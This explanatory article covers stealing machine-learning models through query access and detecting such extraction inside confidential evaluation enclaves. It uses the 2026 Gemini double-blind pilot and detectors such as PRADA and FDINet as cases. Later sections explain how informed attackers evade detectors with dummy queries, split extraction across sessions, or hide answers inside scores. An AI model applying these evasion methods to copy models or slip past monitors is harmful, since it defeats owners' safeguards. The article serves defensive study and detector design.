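# Detecting model-extraction queries without showing them to the model's owner

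## Why a model owner watches queries and an evaluator hides them

Model extraction is the copying of a machine-learning model by sending it queries and using the answers. Many companies keep a model's weights, the numbers that define it, on their own machines and let outsiders use the model only through an interface (an API) that takes in a question and returns an answer. A patient customer can still use the answers to build a rival model at a small fraction of the original cost, so the company that holds the model (the model owner) studies incoming queries for signs of copying.

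This defence is harder to use when the person sending the queries has a good reason to hide them. Evaluators are outside parties who test what a model can do and how safely it behaves, and their tests lose value once the owner has seen them. Engineers can now run a test under mutual confidentiality, where the owner never sees the queries and the evaluator never sees the weights. But the owner then cannot check whether the evaluator is testing the model or copying it.

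### How extraction works

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) gave the attack its modern form in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. Their simplest target is a logistic regression, a small model that turns d input numbers x into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + β)). The owner keeps the d weights w and the constant β secret. But the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), equals w·x + β, so each answer gives the attacker one linear equation, and d + 1 queries give enough to solve for all d + 1 unknowns.

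Three queries are enough to copy a logistic regression model with two input features. Suppose the model returns 0.50 for the input (0, 0), 0.73 for (1, 0) and 0.27 for (0, 1). The log-odds are then about 0, 1 and −1, so the attacker learns the whole model: the intercept β is 0 and the weights are 1 and −1. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a model they had trained themselves on Amazon's service. They needed 650 queries and 70 seconds to make a copy that agreed with the original on every input they tried.

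Nobody can solve a large language model this way. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method. The attacker writes prompts x₁, x₂ and so on, records the model's answers y₁, y₂ and so on, and trains a model M′ to make the sum of L(M′(xᵢ), yᵢ) as small as possible, where L measures how far the copy's answer is from the recorded one. Training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher) is called distillation. Developers often distill their own models to get smaller ones that are cheaper to run. Distillation becomes extraction when the teacher's owner has not agreed to it.

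### What the copier is after

In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) separate attackers by what they want from the copy. Someone who wants the model's abilities only needs a copy that does the task well. Someone who wants its exact behaviour needs a copy that agrees with the original everywhere, including its mistakes, for example to test attacks on the copy before trying them on the original. These aims can conflict. If the original gets 90 of 100 questions right, a perfect imitation also gets 90. A copy that gets 95 right is the better product, but it must disagree with the original on at least five questions.

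Recovering the parameters themselves is even harder, and recovering them exactly from answers alone is impossible. In a common type of neural network, doubling the weights going into a neuron and halving the weights coming out of it changes no answers, so an attacker can't tell the two versions apart by querying them. At best, the attacker can recover a network that always behaves identically. Even that can take too many queries. Jagielski and colleagues construct networks 3k neurons wide that take on the order of pᵏ queries to extract, where p is the number of values each input can take. For 8-bit image pixels (p = 256) and a network 12 neurons wide, that is about four billion queries. Real models may be easier to extract than these worst-case networks, but Zhao and colleagues still call complete recovery impractical for models with billions of parameters. Attackers can recover parts of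 such models, though, as they did from a production model in 2024.

These aims produce different queries, which makes extraction harder to spot. An attacker solving equations can send meaningless inputs, as Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023) point out in their survey *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, and such inputs stand out. But one who wants a student model that is good at mathematics can send good mathematics questions.

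### What a detector does

A detector is a program that reads a stream of queries and decides whether it looks like extraction. A positive verdict is called an alarm. To identify unusual queries, the detector needs a benign baseline, which is a sample of honest queries. Oliynyk and colleagues note that detection alone cannot protect a model because it only informs the owner. Somebody must still respond to the alarm, for example by cutting off access or asking for an explanation.

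A detector's true positive rate is the share of real extraction that sets off its alarm, and its false positive rate is the share of honest queries or sessions that does. Most alarms can be false even when the false positive rate is low. Suppose 50 of 100,000 accounts are working together to copy the model, a proportion that *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) uses to describe a realistic production service. If a detector catches 90% of the copiers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else (these rates are invented), it raises 45 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so roughly 4% of the accounts it flags are copiers.

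Confidential evaluations are much rarer than chat accounts, so the same detector produces fewer false alarms. If an owner hosts 40 evaluation sessions in a year and one is dishonest, it produces on average 0.9 correct alarms and 0.4 false ones, so an alarm is more likely right than wrong. But the 1% false-alarm rate probably does not carry over to evaluations. Evaluators, like people who distil models, send long runs of polished, similar questions on one subject, so any evaluator looks unusual against a baseline of ordinary chat users. Khilar found that honest benchmark runs set off his monitor about as often as distillation did. A detector for evaluations needs a baseline made of evaluations, and there are few of those to collect.

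### Why neither side will show its hand

An evaluator who tests a model through the owner's API sends the owner the questions in plain text. If those questions end up in training data, the next model may have already seen them, and its score will be a poor measure of its ability. This can happen without bad faith. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that researchers had leaked 4.7 million benchmark samples to OpenAI's models just by testing them. It adds that even an owner who wants to keep test questions out of training has difficulty finding them in its logs.

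The evaluator could avoid all this by running the model on its own machines, but owners refuse to hand over the weights. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) lists their reasons as the capital invested in the model, its intellectual property and the danger of its capabilities in the wrong hands. Trask, Messing and colleagues know of no outside evaluator who has received a frontier model's unencrypted weights just to protect a benchmark. An owner also cannot take back weights it has shared, whereas it can quickly close an API account.

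Rajore and colleagues built a platform that supports five ways of running the test, and the choice among them depends mainly on whom one is willing to trust.

| Where the test runs | Who can read the questions | Who can read the weights | What both sides rely on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's API | Evaluator and owner | Owner | The owner's promise not to train on the questions |
| Evaluator's own machine | Evaluator | Evaluator and owner (in practice, open models only) | The evaluator's honesty in running the test |
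| A third party's machine | Evaluator and third party | Owner and third party | The third party |
| Enclave | Evaluator | Owner | The hardware maker and the software inside |
| Cryptographic protocol between the two | Evaluator | Owner | The mathematics and, in the fastest versions, both sides following the protocol |

Only the enclave and the cryptographic protocol give mutual confidentiality, and the protocol needs far more time and data transfer. In Rajore and colleagues' measurements on Llama 2 7B, a small open language model, each test item took 0.053 seconds on an ordinary trusted machine, 0.054 seconds in an enclave and 12.3 seconds with the cryptographic protocol. The protocol also moved about 199,000 gigabytes between the parties over some 5,000 items. Most practical work therefore uses enclaves.

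### Enclaves and attestation

Whoever runs a computer can normally read everything on it. During ordinary use of a language model, the prompt, the answer and the weights are all unencrypted in memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the host's operating system or a person with physical access can read them there. An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is isolated by hardware so that the machine's operator cannot read its memory. The chip creates a fresh encryption key when the enclave starts, encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, and destroys the key when the enclave stops. Recent NVIDIA graphics processors extend this protection to the hardware that runs large models. A session is one run, from loading the model and the queries to shutting down.

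Secrecy from the operator is of little use if the operator can choose what runs inside the enclave, so an enclave also provides attestation, a hardware-signed statement of exactly which software it is running. Trask and colleagues describe the steps. As each layer of software loads, the machine computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip signs the fingerprints with a key derived from secrets the manufacturer burned into it, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check the signature. Each party sends a random number for the enclave to include in the statement, which proves that the statement is fresh, and compares the fingerprints with the ones it expects. The party must also be able to rebuild the software from its source code and get the same fingerprint, because otherwise it can't tell which code the fingerprint represents.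 It sends its data only after these checks, over an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave.

Attestation identifies the software running in an enclave but does not show that it is safe. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, stress that a program in an enclave can still send data over the network or write it to disk, so somebody has to read the code to check what it does. The scheme also assumes that the hardware maker and the cloud company will not collude. Within those limits, it lets two parties who distrust each other run a computation together. Trask and colleagues use the old example of two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without disclosing their balances. Both inspect a small program, check by attestation that the enclave is running it, and send in their figures. The program outputs the richer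 one's name and deletes everything else. A detector could work in much the same way, taking in queries and outputting a verdict.

### The missing reader

Ordinary monitoring assumes that the owner can see the queries, or at least store them for its own program to inspect. *FuseFSS* (2026), a paper on faster cryptographic inference, acknowledges in its impact statement that hiding inputs from a provider may complicate monitoring and abuse prevention. Hiding the inputs also does not stop the model from being copied. *Gecko* (2026), a related system that encrypts the user's data, excludes extraction through ordinary queries from its security goal because such extraction threatens any prediction API.

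This conflict has already prevented at least one evaluation. In June 2026 Anthropic began to keep prompts and answers for at least 30 days on its most capable models. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that effective detection has to correlate data across time and accounts. The rule covered misuse in general, but the reasoning fits extraction well, since a single distillation query looks like an ordinary question. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known series of abstract reasoning tests, then declined to run its verified evaluation of Claude Fable 5 because the rule would have exposed its private test set. In August OpenAI previewed a service in which automated systems read customers' content and pass the company only the category and severity of an alert. By early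 September, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, Anthropic had dropped the requirement.

Owners can take some protective measures without reading the queries. *FuseFSS* suggests access control, query limits and audits of the output. In an evaluation, the owner also knows who the other party is and can hold it to a contract. A query limit is the most obvious measure, but it helps less than one would hope. The test sets in Rajore and colleagues' measurements run from about 1,800 to 10,000 items, and Khilar needed only 3,000 queries to improve a small student model's mathematics, so a limit high enough for a benchmark can also be high enough for a modest theft.

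The first question is whether a program that the owner and evaluator have both agreed on can read the queries inside the enclave in the owner's place and tell the owner something useful without revealing them. The second is whether a dishonest evaluator can evade the program. Evasion is harder to prevent here than in ordinary monitoring. A company can keep its own detector secret, but an evaluator will only let a program read its private questions after inspecting the code, and can then privately test streams of queries against it before the session starts.

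### Transcripts and scores

The risk of extraction depends on what the evaluator takes away at the end. If the evaluator takes a transcript, meaning the model's full answers to its queries, it can pair those answers with its questions and train a copy of the model on them. The enclave doesn't prevent this, because it hides the weights but releases the answers by design.

An accuracy score gives an evaluator far less to train on than the model's answers do. Rajore and colleagues assign each question i a bit zᵢ, equal to 1 if the model's answer matches the correct label and 0 if not, and the accuracy is the sum of the zᵢ divided by the number of questions t. With 1,000 questions, the accuracy can take only 1,001 values, so it carries less than 10 bits of information. The 1,000 answers, at 300 words each, come to roughly two megabytes of text. Even a hundred such sessions would give the evaluator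 under 1,000 bits, far too little to train a language model.

Results can also fall between the two. If the evaluator learns which questions the model got right, it receives up to 1,000 bits per session instead of 10. Tramèr and colleagues tested a similar restriction on small models, using an API that returned only a class label and no probability. Their attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries but still produced copies that matched on more than 99% of inputs. Even a single score can reveal the answers if the evaluator writes the scoring code and nobody limits the size of its output, because a number with enough digits can encode them. The two sides therefore have to agree on the format of the result as well as on the program that computes it.

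An owner might then insist on a single bounded score every time, but evaluators have reasons to resist. It often takes an expert to judge whether a reply to a question about weapons is dangerous, and a percentage alone doesn't show whether a question was faulty or the model misread the instructions. An automated grader inside the enclave could do some of this work, but nobody outside could see its errors. In Trask and colleagues' diagram of their method, only aggregate metrics go back to the evaluator, yet in their pilot with a Google model, the evaluator's staff decrypted the answers and judged them themselves.

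## The 2026 double-blind evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite

On 27 August 2026 Google DeepMind announced that outside evaluators had tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its small, inexpensive models, without showing Google their questions or seeing the model's weights. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes it as the first such test of a proprietary frontier-class model. Both sides had secrets to protect, so the pilot is a good case for working out where a detector could fit.

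Five organisations took part. Google supplied the model and the cloud machine. AVERI (the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a non-profit) ran one evaluation, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran another. MLCommons, a consortium that builds benchmarks, supplied AVERI's prompts. OpenMined, also a non-profit, wrote PySyft, the software that passed code and data between the parties. Staff from all five wrote the technical report, so it is the participants' own account.

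### How the test ran

The owner first publishes a mock interface, which accepts the same inputs as the real model and returns outputs in the same format but contains nothing secret. The evaluator writes and debugs its code against the mock. For a plain question-and-answer test, the two sides can skip this step and agree on a standard interface.

One party then rents the enclave, and the only extra power this gives it is to switch the enclave off. In the pilot, the enclave was a virtual machine on Google Cloud. Its Intel processor encrypted the main memory using a feature called TDX, and it had one NVIDIA H100 graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of its own memory. Even these details reveal something about the model, because weights that run on a single H100 presumably take up less than 80 gigabytes. Owners can regard the size of the weights as highly sensitive, according to McCann-Sayles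 and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, a post on the blog of Tinfoil, which sells enclave hosting.

Each side next asks the enclave for an attestation and checks it before sending its secrets over an encrypted connection. Google streamed in the weights, and AVERI sent its prompts. Both sides also upload their code, and the enclave runs nothing until both have approved the code. Google's model server communicated through a Unix domain socket, which connects programs on the same machine without using the network. The enclave then sends the result to whichever party or parties the two sides chose beforehand, and shuts down.

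AVERI's prompts came from AILuminate, a benchmark that tests how AI systems respond to dangerous requests. They covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* lists 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private test prompts per language. For the pilot, MLCommons drew on a reserve set that no model had ever processed, which would no longer have been true after one run through an ordinary API. Singapore's institute used its own private prompts about harmful content in Singapore's context. Trask and colleagues do not say how many prompts either evaluator used.

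### What it cost

Trask and colleagues say the enclave adds less than 5% computing overhead, but they took that figure from a 2023 NVIDIA blog post and report no measurement of their own. The overhead depends on the workload. In Rajore and colleagues' measurements, an enclave that barely slowed Llama 2 7B added about 18% to the running time of BERT, a much smaller model. McCann-Sayles and Verma give 5–7% for ordinary production use.

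They also report a much higher overhead, 33–38%, from tests by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank. Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight graphics processors while a tool copied out the model's internal activations. Encryption slows traffic between the main processor and the graphics processors but hardly affects the computation itself. Normally the software records the hundreds of instructions needed to produce one token and replays them with a single command. The copying tool can't work during a replay, so the main processor has to send each instruction separately over the encrypted link. With replay switched off and no tool attached, the overhead was still 33%. A detector that reads only the text of queries should therefore add little overhead, whereas one that reads activations could add a lot until somebody redesigns the tools.

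The human work takes longer than the computation. OpenMined had rehearsed the procedure in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues explain in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of the biology dataset CAMEL-bio stood in for the institute's secret questions. With everyone on one call, writing, approving and running the computation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which 1 minute and 11 seconds was spent waiting for the machine. Two years later, Trask and colleagues still name legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck. A detector would add to that work, because both sides would have to read its code too.

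### Hiding code as well as data

Attestation is of limited use to a party that cannot read the attested software. In the 2024 rehearsal, the researcher could see the model's whole architecture, which did no harm because GPT-2 is public. With a real product, the owner wants to hide its inference code because the code would reveal how the model is built, and the evaluator may want to hide its testing methods.

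PySyft's solution relies on even secret programs being made of ordinary parts. A function that adds two arrays of numbers reveals nothing, since the secret is how the programmer combines thousands of such functions. Each side may therefore redact parts of its code, as long as those parts call only functions on an allow-list. No function on the list can send data over the network or write it anywhere it could leave from. A tool called syft-restrict checks the hidden parts, and the enclave sends the result to the other side along with the redacted code.

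Suppose Google blacks out forty lines of its inference code. AVERI cannot tell which matrices those lines multiply or in what order, but it learns that they contain only operations such as multiplication and addition. It can also read all the remaining code, including the line that returns the answer. If one of the forty lines opened a network connection, the check would fail and AVERI could refuse to approve the code.

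The allow-list stops the evaluator's hidden code from sending data out except through the official result, but it does not control what the result contains. The code could encode the model's answers in the result using only arithmetic, so the two sides still need to agree on the result's size and format.

The method also partly failed during the pilot because Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite depends on proprietary functions that open-source libraries don't contain, and replacing them was too large an engineering job. AVERI therefore could not inspect all of Google's code, and the allow-list could not cover the rest. Google told AVERI about the problem, and AVERI accepted the arrangement with Google's assurance, but no proof, that the uninspected code would not copy the prompts.

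### What the evaluators took on trust

Trask and colleagues admit two further gaps. First, nobody outside Google can confirm that the source code it publishes for the enclave's operating system produces the fingerprints it publishes, because each build requires signing keys that Google keeps private. Outsiders have, however, validated the build process. Second, Google's own services sign and verify the attestation report, so an evaluator who relies on the report is relying partly on Google.

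All three gaps weaken the protection of the prompts against Google, but none makes it easier for an evaluator to get the weights. The assumption that the cloud company and the chip maker will not collude is persuasive when the cloud company is neutral. In the pilot, however, Google was the cloud company and also owned the model, supplied the operating system and verified the attestation. Intel and NVIDIA were independent of both sides, but an evaluator has to trust Intel for the lowest layer of software, which is closed. Trask and colleagues point out that this layer is the same for every customer, so an operator cannot alter it to target one evaluator.

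The evaluators still gained some protection over an ordinary API, where test questions can leak into training data by accident. In the pilot, Google would have had to steal them deliberately. Google already offered evaluators contracts and systems that keep no logs, so they were still relying on a promise, but one that would be harder to break.

Physical access to the machine is a separate weakness. *Attestable Audits* (2025), which describes a prototype for running safety benchmarks in Amazon's enclaves, cites several kinds of published attack. In a side-channel attack, the attacker infers secrets from indirect traces such as timing. In a memory-aliasing attack, which De Meulemeester and colleagues published in 2025, two addresses lead to the same physical memory, so an attacker can use one to interfere with data that the chip is protecting at the other. Attestation helps with known flaws,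 because a party can refuse to use a machine that runs a vulnerable version, but it cannot help if the chip's secret keys leak, because whoever holds them could sign a statement about software that isn't running. The company that hosts the machine is best placed to try such attacks. The questions are at risk if the owner hosts it, and the weights are at risk if the evaluator does. An evaluator who could read the weights would have no need to copy the model through queries. As host, the evaluator could also show the owner a valid-looking attestation for an enclave with a detector while running one without. An owner who fears extraction should therefore host the machine itself or agree on a neutral data centre.

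*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes stronger hardware for rival states that want to check each other's AI work. A tamper-proof enclosure would hold each AI chip and a second processor that handles everything going in and out. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, it would wipe its secrets, including the key that signs attestations. This would protect against a hostile host, but it is still a proposal, and Petrie and colleagues expect that early versions may have to compromise on security.

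### The answers that left the enclave

AVERI's staff could read the model's full answers, although Trask and colleagues' diagram sends the evaluator only aggregate metrics. The written procedure allows this because it lets the parties choose who receives the result and doesn't limit what it contains. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses.

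For an owner worried about extraction, the pilot was worse than running an ordinary API. An API customer also receives the model's answers, but the owner can keep a record of the exchange. In the pilot, the evaluator had the full transcript and the owner had nothing to examine afterwards.

AILuminate prompts would be poor training data for a student model, since a well-behaved model refuses many of them and the student would mostly learn when to refuse. A dishonest evaluator would use mathematics or programming questions instead. The published procedure has no step to catch this switch, because Google approves the evaluator's code but never sees its prompts. The code could limit how much an evaluator extracts by capping the number of queries and the length of each answer. If the answers included detailed numerical outputs as well as text, the evaluator might also recover some of the model's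 parameters.

The pilot itself exposed little worth stealing, because Google had sold access to Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite through its public API since 2025. Confidential evaluation will be most useful for models and forms of access that the public does not have. McCann-Sayles and Verma list some of what auditors want, including access without safety classifiers, the model's chain of thought (the working it writes out before answering) and its internal activations. All of these would help someone copy the model more than ordinary answers would.

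Other designs let less out of the enclave. Rajore and colleagues' platform runs the evaluation and posts the results on a public leaderboard. In Petrie and colleagues' design, the hardware would guarantee to both parties that it reveals only the final result. In the 2024 rehearsal, the output went only to the researcher who had started the run, under policies that both sides had approved beforehand. Pour Demain's design restricts and monitors the data that an auditor can export, because its auditors can look at activations and gradients.

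Evaluators could get more than a bare score without receiving a transcript in two ways. An automated grader could run inside the enclave, and AILuminate already has specially tuned models that could in principle do this. Alternatively, a human grader could read the answers in a controlled room and leave with only what they remember. Petrie and colleagues suggest this rule for representatives inspecting records of computing work when a machine can't settle a claim automatically. Human grading would be slow for thousands of answers but might suit a few hundred difficult ones.

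### Where a detector could sit

Trask and colleagues don't describe any monitoring of the evaluator's queries, but a program inside the enclave could check for extraction at three points in their procedure.

| Point in the run | What a detector could read | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| When the evaluator uploads its prompts | The whole prompt set at once, before the model has answered anything | Any prompts that the evaluator's code writes during the run, and all the answers |
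| Between the evaluator's code and the model server | Every query and every answer, in order | The evaluator's other sessions |
| When the enclave releases the result | Everything about to leave, including its size and whether it contains full answers | Queries whose answers the evaluator's code has disguised or condensed |

A check at upload can stop a dishonest session before the model has produced any output. It is enough for a fixed list of questions, but many safety tests are conversations in which the evaluator's code writes each message in response to the last answer. A check in the middle position covers both cases, because every query has to reach the model server. A check on the result would also help, since an owner who knows that only a short score is leaving has less reason to worry about the queries.

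The evaluator will want to inspect the detector's code, which should be easier than inspecting Google's inference code was. A detector can be a small program written entirely with open-source libraries, so the evaluator could inspect all of it. The enclave would also output the detector's verdict, and the hardest part of the design is getting the two sides to agree on who receives that verdict and how much it may reveal.

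A detector in the enclave would have some advantages over one monitoring an API. All the queries it checks would be known to come from one party, whereas someone copying a model through an API can spread queries over many accounts. Google, as the host, could also measure how long the machine ran and how much encrypted data went in and out, without seeing the contents. These measurements would give Google a rough upper limit on how much text an evaluator had taken.

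The detector's weakness is that it keeps no data from earlier sessions. The enclave destroys its memory key when it shuts down, so if an evaluator divides a large extraction among ten evaluations, each detector checks only a tenth of it. The enclave could save an encrypted record for the next session, but the evaluator would then have to accept that some trace of its questions remains after the test.

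## PRADA and later detectors that look for unusual queries

A detector between the evaluator's code and the model server can read every query in order, but it needs a rule for telling extraction from honest use. Between 2018 and 2023, researchers proposed many rules for image classifiers, models that assign a picture one of a fixed list of labels. Their error rates can't be applied to language models. The designs still matter because they differ in how much they store and what they need from the owner, and because researchers measured how much extra effort an informed attacker needs to evade several of them.

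### How PRADA works

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) relies on the fact that the distance between two random points in a box roughly follows a normal distribution, the bell-shaped curve. A picture of 28 × 28 grey pixels is a list of 784 numbers, so it can be treated as a point, and the distance between two pictures can be measured. Juuti and colleagues expected the distances between an honest client's pictures to form a bell curve too. Someone copying a model generates many of the pictures and so controls the distances, which should distort the curve.

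For each client, PRADA stores a selection of past pictures, sorted by the label the model gave them, and a list of distances. Each new picture goes through the same steps:

1. The model labels the picture, for example as a 7.
2. PRADA measures the distance from the new picture to every stored 7 and adds the smallest one to the list.
3. If that smallest distance is above a cut-off, PRADA also stores the picture. The cut-off is the average of the smallest distances among the stored 7s, minus one standard deviation, so near-duplicates take up no memory.
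4. Once the list holds more than 100 distances, PRADA ignores any that lie more than three standard deviations from the average and computes a score, W, for how closely the rest fit a bell curve.
5. If W is below a threshold δ, PRADA raises the alarm.

The score is the Shapiro–Wilk statistic, W = (Σ aᵢx₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ (xᵢ − x̄)², where x₍ᵢ₎ are the distances sorted from smallest to largest, x̄ is their average, and aᵢ are constants derived from the bell curve. The numerator estimates the spread the distances would have if they followed a bell curve, and the denominator measures their actual spread. W is close to 1 for a bell curve and lower for other shapes.

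Suppose an honest client's ten distances are 6, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 11 and 12. For ten values, the test multiplies the gap between the largest and smallest by 0.574, the gap between the second largest and second smallest by 0.329, and the remaining three gaps, moving inwards, by 0.214, 0.122 and 0.040. These products add up to 5.43, and the square of that is 29.5. Dividing by 30, the sum of the squared differences between the distances and their mean, gives a W of 0.98.

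An attacker might send three real pictures, at distances of 8, 9 and 10, and then make seven more by changing every pixel of an earlier picture by 0.1. Changing 784 pixels by 0.1 moves a picture by √(784 × 0.1²) = 2.8, so the next seven distances are all 2.8. The top of the fraction is 53.1 and the bottom is 82.7, which gives a W of 0.64. This is below the thresholds of 0.87 to 0.96 that Juuti and colleagues used, so with enough queries following these patterns, PRADA would flag the attacker and pass the honest client.

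### What PRADA caught and missed

Juuti and colleagues protected two models, one that reads handwritten digits with 98% accuracy and one that recognises 43 kinds of German traffic sign with 95% accuracy. They ran four attacks against them, two from earlier work and two of their own, and counted the queries each attacker sent before PRADA raised an alarm.

| Attack | How it makes queries | Digits, δ = 0.96 | Traffic signs, δ = 0.87 | Traffic signs, δ = 0.94 |
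|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr | Random pictures, then pictures near the border between two labels | 5,560 | 5,020 | 5,020 |
| Papernot | Some real pictures, then fixed steps away from them | 120 | 430 | 430 |
| T-RND | Some real pictures, then steps towards randomly picked labels | 130 | Missed | 440 |
| COLOR | Some real pictures, then shifted colours | Not tested | 550 | 440 |

Most alarms came shortly after the attacker switched from real pictures to synthetic ones, which happened after 100 queries for digits and 430 for traffic signs. The simulated honest clients sent 6,000 pictures each and set off no alarms at the thresholds of 0.96 for digits and 0.87 for signs. The T-RND attack went undetected on traffic signs because its large steps produced distances similar to those between real photographs of signs.

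Raising the threshold to 0.94 caught it, but also caused false alarms for one kind of honest user. Juuti and colleagues simulated a car that photographs each sign 30 times as it approaches. Pictures of the same sign are close together and far from pictures of other signs, so the distances don't form a bell curve. The 0.1% false positive rate they report at this threshold excludes those sequences. Safety evaluators often reword questions to check whether a model refuses consistently, and a test set with 30 rewordings of every question would probably cluster the same way.

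An attacker can learn a lot even when the alarm comes early. With only the 100 real digits sent before the alarm, Juuti and colleagues' copying method produced a model that agreed with the original about 83% of the time. The full attack, with 102,400 queries, raised this to 98%. For traffic signs, which are harder, the real pictures gave 32% agreement and the best full attack gave 62.5%.

### The price of dummy queries

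A dummy query is one that the attacker sends only to make the query stream look ordinary. When Juuti and colleagues measured the overhead of dummy queries, they assumed the attacker knew everything about PRADA, including its threshold. An evaluator who has inspected a detector's code before a session is in the same position as that attacker.

The attacker needed between 3 and 10 dummies for each useful query, depending on the attack and the model. The T-RND attack on digits needed 4,764 dummies to hide 1,600 useful queries, while Papernot's attack on the same model needed 14,274. These figures are lower bounds, because Juuti and colleagues calculated which distances the dummies should have without making pictures that had them. When they tried to make such pictures, adding random noise left two visible peaks in the distances, and trial and error soon required testing thousands of candidates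 to find one that worked.

The overhead of dummy queries matters more in an evaluation than on an open API, because the owner can cap the number of queries. Under a cap of 10,000, an attacker who needs 3 dummies per useful query gets 2,500 useful queries, and one who needs 10 gets about 900. Both are fewer than the 3,000 that Khilar used to improve a small student model. These overheads come from image classifiers and would differ for text, but a cap and a detector together limit an attacker more than either does alone.

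PRADA examines each client separately, so an attacker can also spread queries over many clients or several enclave sessions. A detector that needs 100 distances before it runs its test would never run it in a session that produces fewer.

### Attackers who send ordinary pictures

PRADA looks for manufactured queries, but many attackers instead download photographs, send them to the model and train a copy on the answers. In *FDINET*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2023) re-tested PRADA against two such attacks, Knockoff and ActiveThief, on four image tasks. They set PRADA's threshold to give few false alarms on a validation set and ran it on 500 queries at a time.

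On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, PRADA still caught every attack that altered pictures step by step. But it flagged 28% of the Knockoff batches, 39% of the ActiveThief batches and 36% of the honest ones, which is little better than guessing. On traffic signs it caught 0% of the Knockoff batches and 1% of the ActiveThief ones. These results come from the makers of a rival detector, but Dziedzic, Kaleem and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, also note that PRADA does not generalise to attacks that use only natural data.

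Yao and colleagues' own detector, FDINet, compares queries with the owner's training data instead of with each other. For each label it picks anchors, which are training pictures that the model classifies with high confidence (100 per label for CIFAR-10 and 20 for the other tasks). Each layer of a neural network turns a picture into a new list of numbers, called features. FDINet measures the distance between the query's features and each anchor's features at five layers, which gives 5 × 100 = 500 distances per query for CIFAR-10.

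A small classifier then decides from these distances whether the query looks foreign. Yao and colleagues trained it on the owner's training pictures, labeled honest, and pictures from another source, labeled suspicious. A single classification is unreliable, so FDINet raises the alarm when the share of foreign-looking queries in a batch of 50 passes a threshold, which was 47% for CIFAR-10. It caught 80% to 100% of attack batches, depending on the task and the attack, with at most 4.1% false alarms. Its lowest figures, 80% for Knockoff and 82% for ActiveThief, were on CIFAR-10, where the attacker's photographs partly overlapped with the owner's data.

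That overlap is usual when someone distils a language model. Ordinary mathematics questions, for instance, closely resemble what the model has seen in training. An evaluator's questions about rare pathogens, or new puzzles written so that the model can't have memorised them, are probably further from the training data. A detector that treats this distance as suspicious could therefore flag an honest evaluator and miss someone copying the model.

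FDINet is hard to fool in some cases and easy in others. Yao and colleagues let the attacker adjust pictures until, as measured by a public model, they resembled the owner's training data. Detection of the two attacks that used purely synthetic pictures stayed above 98%, but detection of Knockoff on CIFAR-10 fell from 80% to 51% with one public model and 32% with another. The researchers also tried adding honest pictures as dummy queries until the batches passed. Hiding 50,000 useful queries took between 75,025 and 240,634 honest ones, or 1.5 to 4.8 for each useful query. Evading PRADA took more dummies per useful query, and they were also hard to make, whereas the dummies used against FDINet are just honest pictures.

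### Linking clients who work together

FDINet also tries to recognise when an extraction has been divided among several clients. Yao and colleagues noticed that queries from the same extraction method have similar distances to the anchors. FDINet therefore runs a statistical test on whether two suspicious clients' average distances differ, and treats the clients as partners if it finds no significant difference. In a simulation with 100 clients, of whom between 2 and 20 were working together, it classified more than 91% of pairs correctly.

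Each client in that simulation sent 50,000 queries, and most benchmarks are much smaller. The test counts a failure to find a difference between clients as evidence of cooperation. Differences are harder to detect with less data, so more unconnected clients will look like partners. FDINet also had trouble telling Knockoff users from ActiveThief users, because both drew on the same collection of pictures. Two honest evaluators who use the same public benchmark would look alike for the same reason.

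This kind of link could still help detect extraction spread over several enclave sessions, because the enclave would need to keep only the distances, not the questions. However, even the distances would reveal something about the subject of the questions.

### Detectors with and without memory

PRADA depends on a history of each client's queries, which an attacker can break up by using several accounts. *SAME* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) keeps no history and scores each query separately. The score has two parts. The first measures how well an autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild pictures from partly hidden versions, rebuilds the query. The autoencoder is trained only on the owner's training data, so it does worse on pictures unlike that data. For the second part, an auxiliary model labels the rebuilt picture, and SAME measures how far its answer differs from the original model's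 answer to the query. This part catches slightly altered training pictures, which the autoencoder rebuilds well.

On digits, SAME gave a random Knockoff query a higher score than a random honest one 99% of the time. On CIFAR-10 it did so 84% of the time, and a threshold that caught 95% of Knockoff's queries also flagged 44% of honest ones. Xie and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows how SAME works.

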